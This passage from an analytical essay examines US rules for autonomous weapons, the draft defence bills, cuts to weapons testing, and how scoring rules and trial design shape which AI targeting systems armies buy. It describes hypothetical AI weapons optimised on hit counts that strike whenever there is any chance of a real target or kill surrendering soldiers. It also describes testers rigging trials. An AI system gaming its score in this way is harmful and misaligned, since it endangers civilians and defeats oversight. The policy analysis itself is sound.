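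The directive doesn't apply to cyber defence, and it exempts most missile defence from senior approval. Of the uses where results-driven AI appeals most to armies, only drone swarms used for attack are fully covered. Even for those, the directive mostly requires weapons to follow orders. It defines a failure as a system not working as intended, and an "unintended engagement" as an attack that the commander didn't intend or that does more collateral damage than the law of war and the commander's orders allow. A drone that stays within its orders and the law is acceptable under these definitions, even if most soldiers in its place would have held their fire.

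### A late update and an unfinished bill

President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed on September 3. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The memorandum calls for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" and doesn't mention restraint, which gives some idea of what to expect from the update. It also requires a yearly review of the directive, so even a strict update might not last long.

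Congress could make the rules more durable by putting them in a statute. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence bill for 2027 that would do this. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would turn the existing review process into law and require every covered system to have:

- supervision by a human operator, with a way to intervene or end an attack
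- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- records of the targets it selected and the logic it used

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft essentially bans applying lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgement, the same vague phrase the directive uses. Liang notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it wasn't trying to slow the military down.

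The records and the repository would do the most to change which systems armies buy, because buyers could compare systems by how often they nearly hit friendly aircraft as well as by their hits. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the draft doesn't address the deputy secretary's power to waive reviews, so it is unclear whether waivers would still be allowed.

The House version is much looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for each use of force. The House passed it 216 to 212 on July 22. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked their own chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to the defense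 bill.

In September POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, expected negotiators from the two chambers to start merging the texts, possibly using the Senate committee's draft even though the full Senate had never debated it. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress had apparently not passed a final bill by early December, and any bill it doesn't finish will lapse when its term ends in January. The strictest rules are therefore still a proposal, and the main obstacles so far have had little to do with AI.

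### Fewer testers and a new command

The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created this office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons they were eager to buy. Two years later, after tests the office oversaw, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which the army had spent about $1.8 billion.

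Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. Hegseth had already ordered it in 2025 to reduce its staff from 94 people to 46. Congress can still restore the money, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had only a draft of the defence spending bill in mid-November. If the cut goes through, it will favour results-driven systems even if nobody prefers them. Rare faults take many tests to find, while successes show up at once, so an office with a third of the money will miss a larger share of the faults than of the successes.

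Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. So far it is mostly a planning team called Project Agincourt, and the command itself is due to start work in October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations" and bring engineers and front-line units together in short cycles of adaptation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of November 30 that sets out the command's mission. That mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate some of his own powers if Congress doesn't grant the ones the command needs.

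This command would make rounds of selection more frequent, as Ukraine's online weapons store has done. The cost exchange is also a convenient proxy, because anyone can calculate it from two price lists and it doesn't account for civilians. A congressional staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the Senate draft would give the command some authority over testing and limited authority to buy. The same organisation could then choose a weapon, test it and report how well it had done.

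Soldiers who buy their own drones soon find out which ones crash or attack their own side, and they have a strong reason to reject them. By letting soldiers choose, the command could therefore make its drones more reliable while weakening any restraint that protects only other people.

### Changing what the score counts

A government can also change what its officials reward. Suppose a targeting system earns 1 point for a correct strike, loses k points for striking something it should have left alone, and earns r points for correctly holding fire. If p is the probability that a target is genuine, a strike is worth p − (1 − p)k on average, and holding fire is worth (1 − p)r. The system should strike only if

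p > (k + r)/(1 + k + r)

If the score counts only hits, the system should strike whenever there is any chance that the target is genuine. If a hit earns 1 point and a wrong strike loses 4, it should strike only when it is more than 80% sure. Adding 5 points for each correct refusal raises this threshold to 90%. The buyer can therefore choose how cautious the system should be, provided that someone detects its mistakes.

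That is a serious problem on a battlefield. If investigators find only one mistaken strike in five, a penalty of 4 works like a penalty of 0.8, and the system needs to be only 44% sure. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and reported in 2017 that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the American-led coalition had acknowledged. A penalty for civilian deaths would have had little effect on a system trained on the coalition's figures.

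Trials avoid this problem because the testers know which targets are genuine. In the following invented trial, two air-defence systems face 200 hostile drones and 800 friendly or civilian aircraft.

| Invented trial | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones shot down | 190 | 180 |
| Friendly or civilian aircraft shot down | 12 | 2 |
| Score for hits alone | 190 | 180 |
| Score with 5 points off for each friendly or civilian aircraft | 130 | 170 |

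An air force that counts only hits buys A, but it buys B if it also penalises false alarms by more than 1 point per aircraft.

But the outcome also depends on who designs the trial. If it included only 80 friendly or civilian aircraft and the error rates stayed the same, A would shoot down 1.2 of them on average and B 0.2. Even with the 5-point penalty, A would then win by 184 points to 179. An official who wanted A to win could arrange it by including fewer friendly or civilian aircraft, without changing the systems or the scoring rule. This is the best reason to keep the people who design the tests separate from those whose careers depend on the results.

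A weighted score can also rank one system above the other when neither is good enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine missiles. If each sortie gave an air-defence system one chance to make a mistake, A would have shot down about 615 coalition aircraft and B about 100. A buyer therefore needs a maximum error rate as well as a penalty, so that a system that makes too many mistakes is rejected however many hits it scores.

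Under the 2026 defence act, a Pentagon team has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models' performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum standards, and that the Pentagon doesn't have to finish its first assessments until January 2028. That is slow compared with Hegseth's 30-day deadline for putting new models into use. The assessment requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a powerful tool used by a few dozen targeting officers.

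### Opponents that adapt

Directive 3000.09 requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their tactics once they see how a weapon behaves. Such tests can expose faults that millions of ordinary contests miss. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described a program they had trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, a system far better at Go than any human. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although amateur players could beat the program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and those games had not included this kind of attack.

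These tests make systems more reliable, but they can also select against restraint. If a drone doesn't attack soldiers who raise their hands, an intelligent opponent will notice and have some soldiers pretend to surrender. If the score counts only hits, that drone will score lower than one that shoots everybody. To avoid favouring the more ruthless drone, testers would have to include people who are really surrendering and count each one the drone kills as a failure.

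### Limiting how far training may go

A buyer could also regulate the training. In the earlier formula, the developer chooses β, which sets the penalty for departing from what people would do. A defence ministry could instead cap how far the finished system diverges from the imitation model, and reject any system that exceeds the cap. The directive sets no such limit.

The details of the limit would matter a great deal, because the usual measure of divergence is an average, which can stay low even if training makes one very rare plan much likelier. With a maximum of 0.1, a plan that people choose 1% of the time could rise to at most about 8%, but a plan that people choose once in a million times could rise to 1.2%, making it about 12,000 times likelier. A limit on the average is therefore poorly suited to preventing rare plans such as escalation or massacre.

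It would work better to limit how many times more likely each plan can become than it is among people. With a tenfold limit, the common plan can reach 10% and the rare one only 1 in 100,000. The limit would have to apply to whole plans, because a tenfold limit on each step of a twenty-step plan would allow a 10²⁰-fold increase overall.

Even a well-designed limit depends on whom the system imitates. A system that stayed close to the conduct of the policemen at Józefów would have protected nobody, so the ministry would need demonstrations by people who had fought within the law. It would also need access to the supplier's models and calculations to enforce the limit. Missile defence may offer no useful human conduct to copy, because people are too slow. The measure therefore suits systems that plan operations or advise commanders much better than it suits interceptors.

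### The state that binds itself alone

The main objection to all these rules is that a state that follows them will lose to one that doesn't. This could happen through jamming. Suppose jamming cuts the radio link to 70 of every 100 attack drones, and drones that continue their attack hit their targets 60% of the time. An army whose drones can choose targets alone gets 60 hits, while one whose drones must break off when they lose contact with an operator gets 18. Just Security reports, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that since February 2025 Russia has used a drone called the V2U, which can work without a radio link and reportedly selects its own targets.

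The directive puts American forces at much less of a disadvantage than this example suggests. It lets a drone keep chasing a target that an operator has already picked, even after the link fails, and it lets officials approve fully autonomous weapons. Engineers can reduce the disadvantage further. Both Russia and Ukraine now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, so the operator stays in control until impact. However, the cables limit the drones' range.

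Some restraint is also militarily useful. Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system calculates where each incoming rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. Each time it correctly holds fire, it saves an interceptor that costs tens of thousands of dollars and that, in a large attack, may be needed to protect a town. Unreliable weapons lose much of their value because commanders stop trusting them. Paul Scharre recounts that after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, crews kept their launchers on standby, which gave up some of the speed that made automatic fire attractive.

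Allies can also make restraint worthwhile, because they supply bases, intelligence and weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) quotes the view that Congress is responding partly to allies' concern about American legal and ethical exposure. In autumn 2025 Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false.

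These cases only partly answer the objection. Iron Dome saves Israel's interceptors when it holds fire, and a cautious Patriot crew protects its own side's pilots, but neither shows that an army gains by sparing foreign civilians. An army usually gains from that only when it needs something from an ally who cares about them, and the United States continued its strikes in the Caribbean whatever Britain did. A state with few allies who would object, such as Russia, has even less to lose.

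The other weakness is that the benefits of an ally's trust can take years to arrive. Over ten years, that trust may be worth more than a few hundred drone strikes, but a country that might lose a city next week can't wait that long. Ukraine has to weigh its allies' trust against its immediate military needs, because it depends on foreign governments that care how it fights, while jamming makes drones that choose their own targets more useful to it every month.
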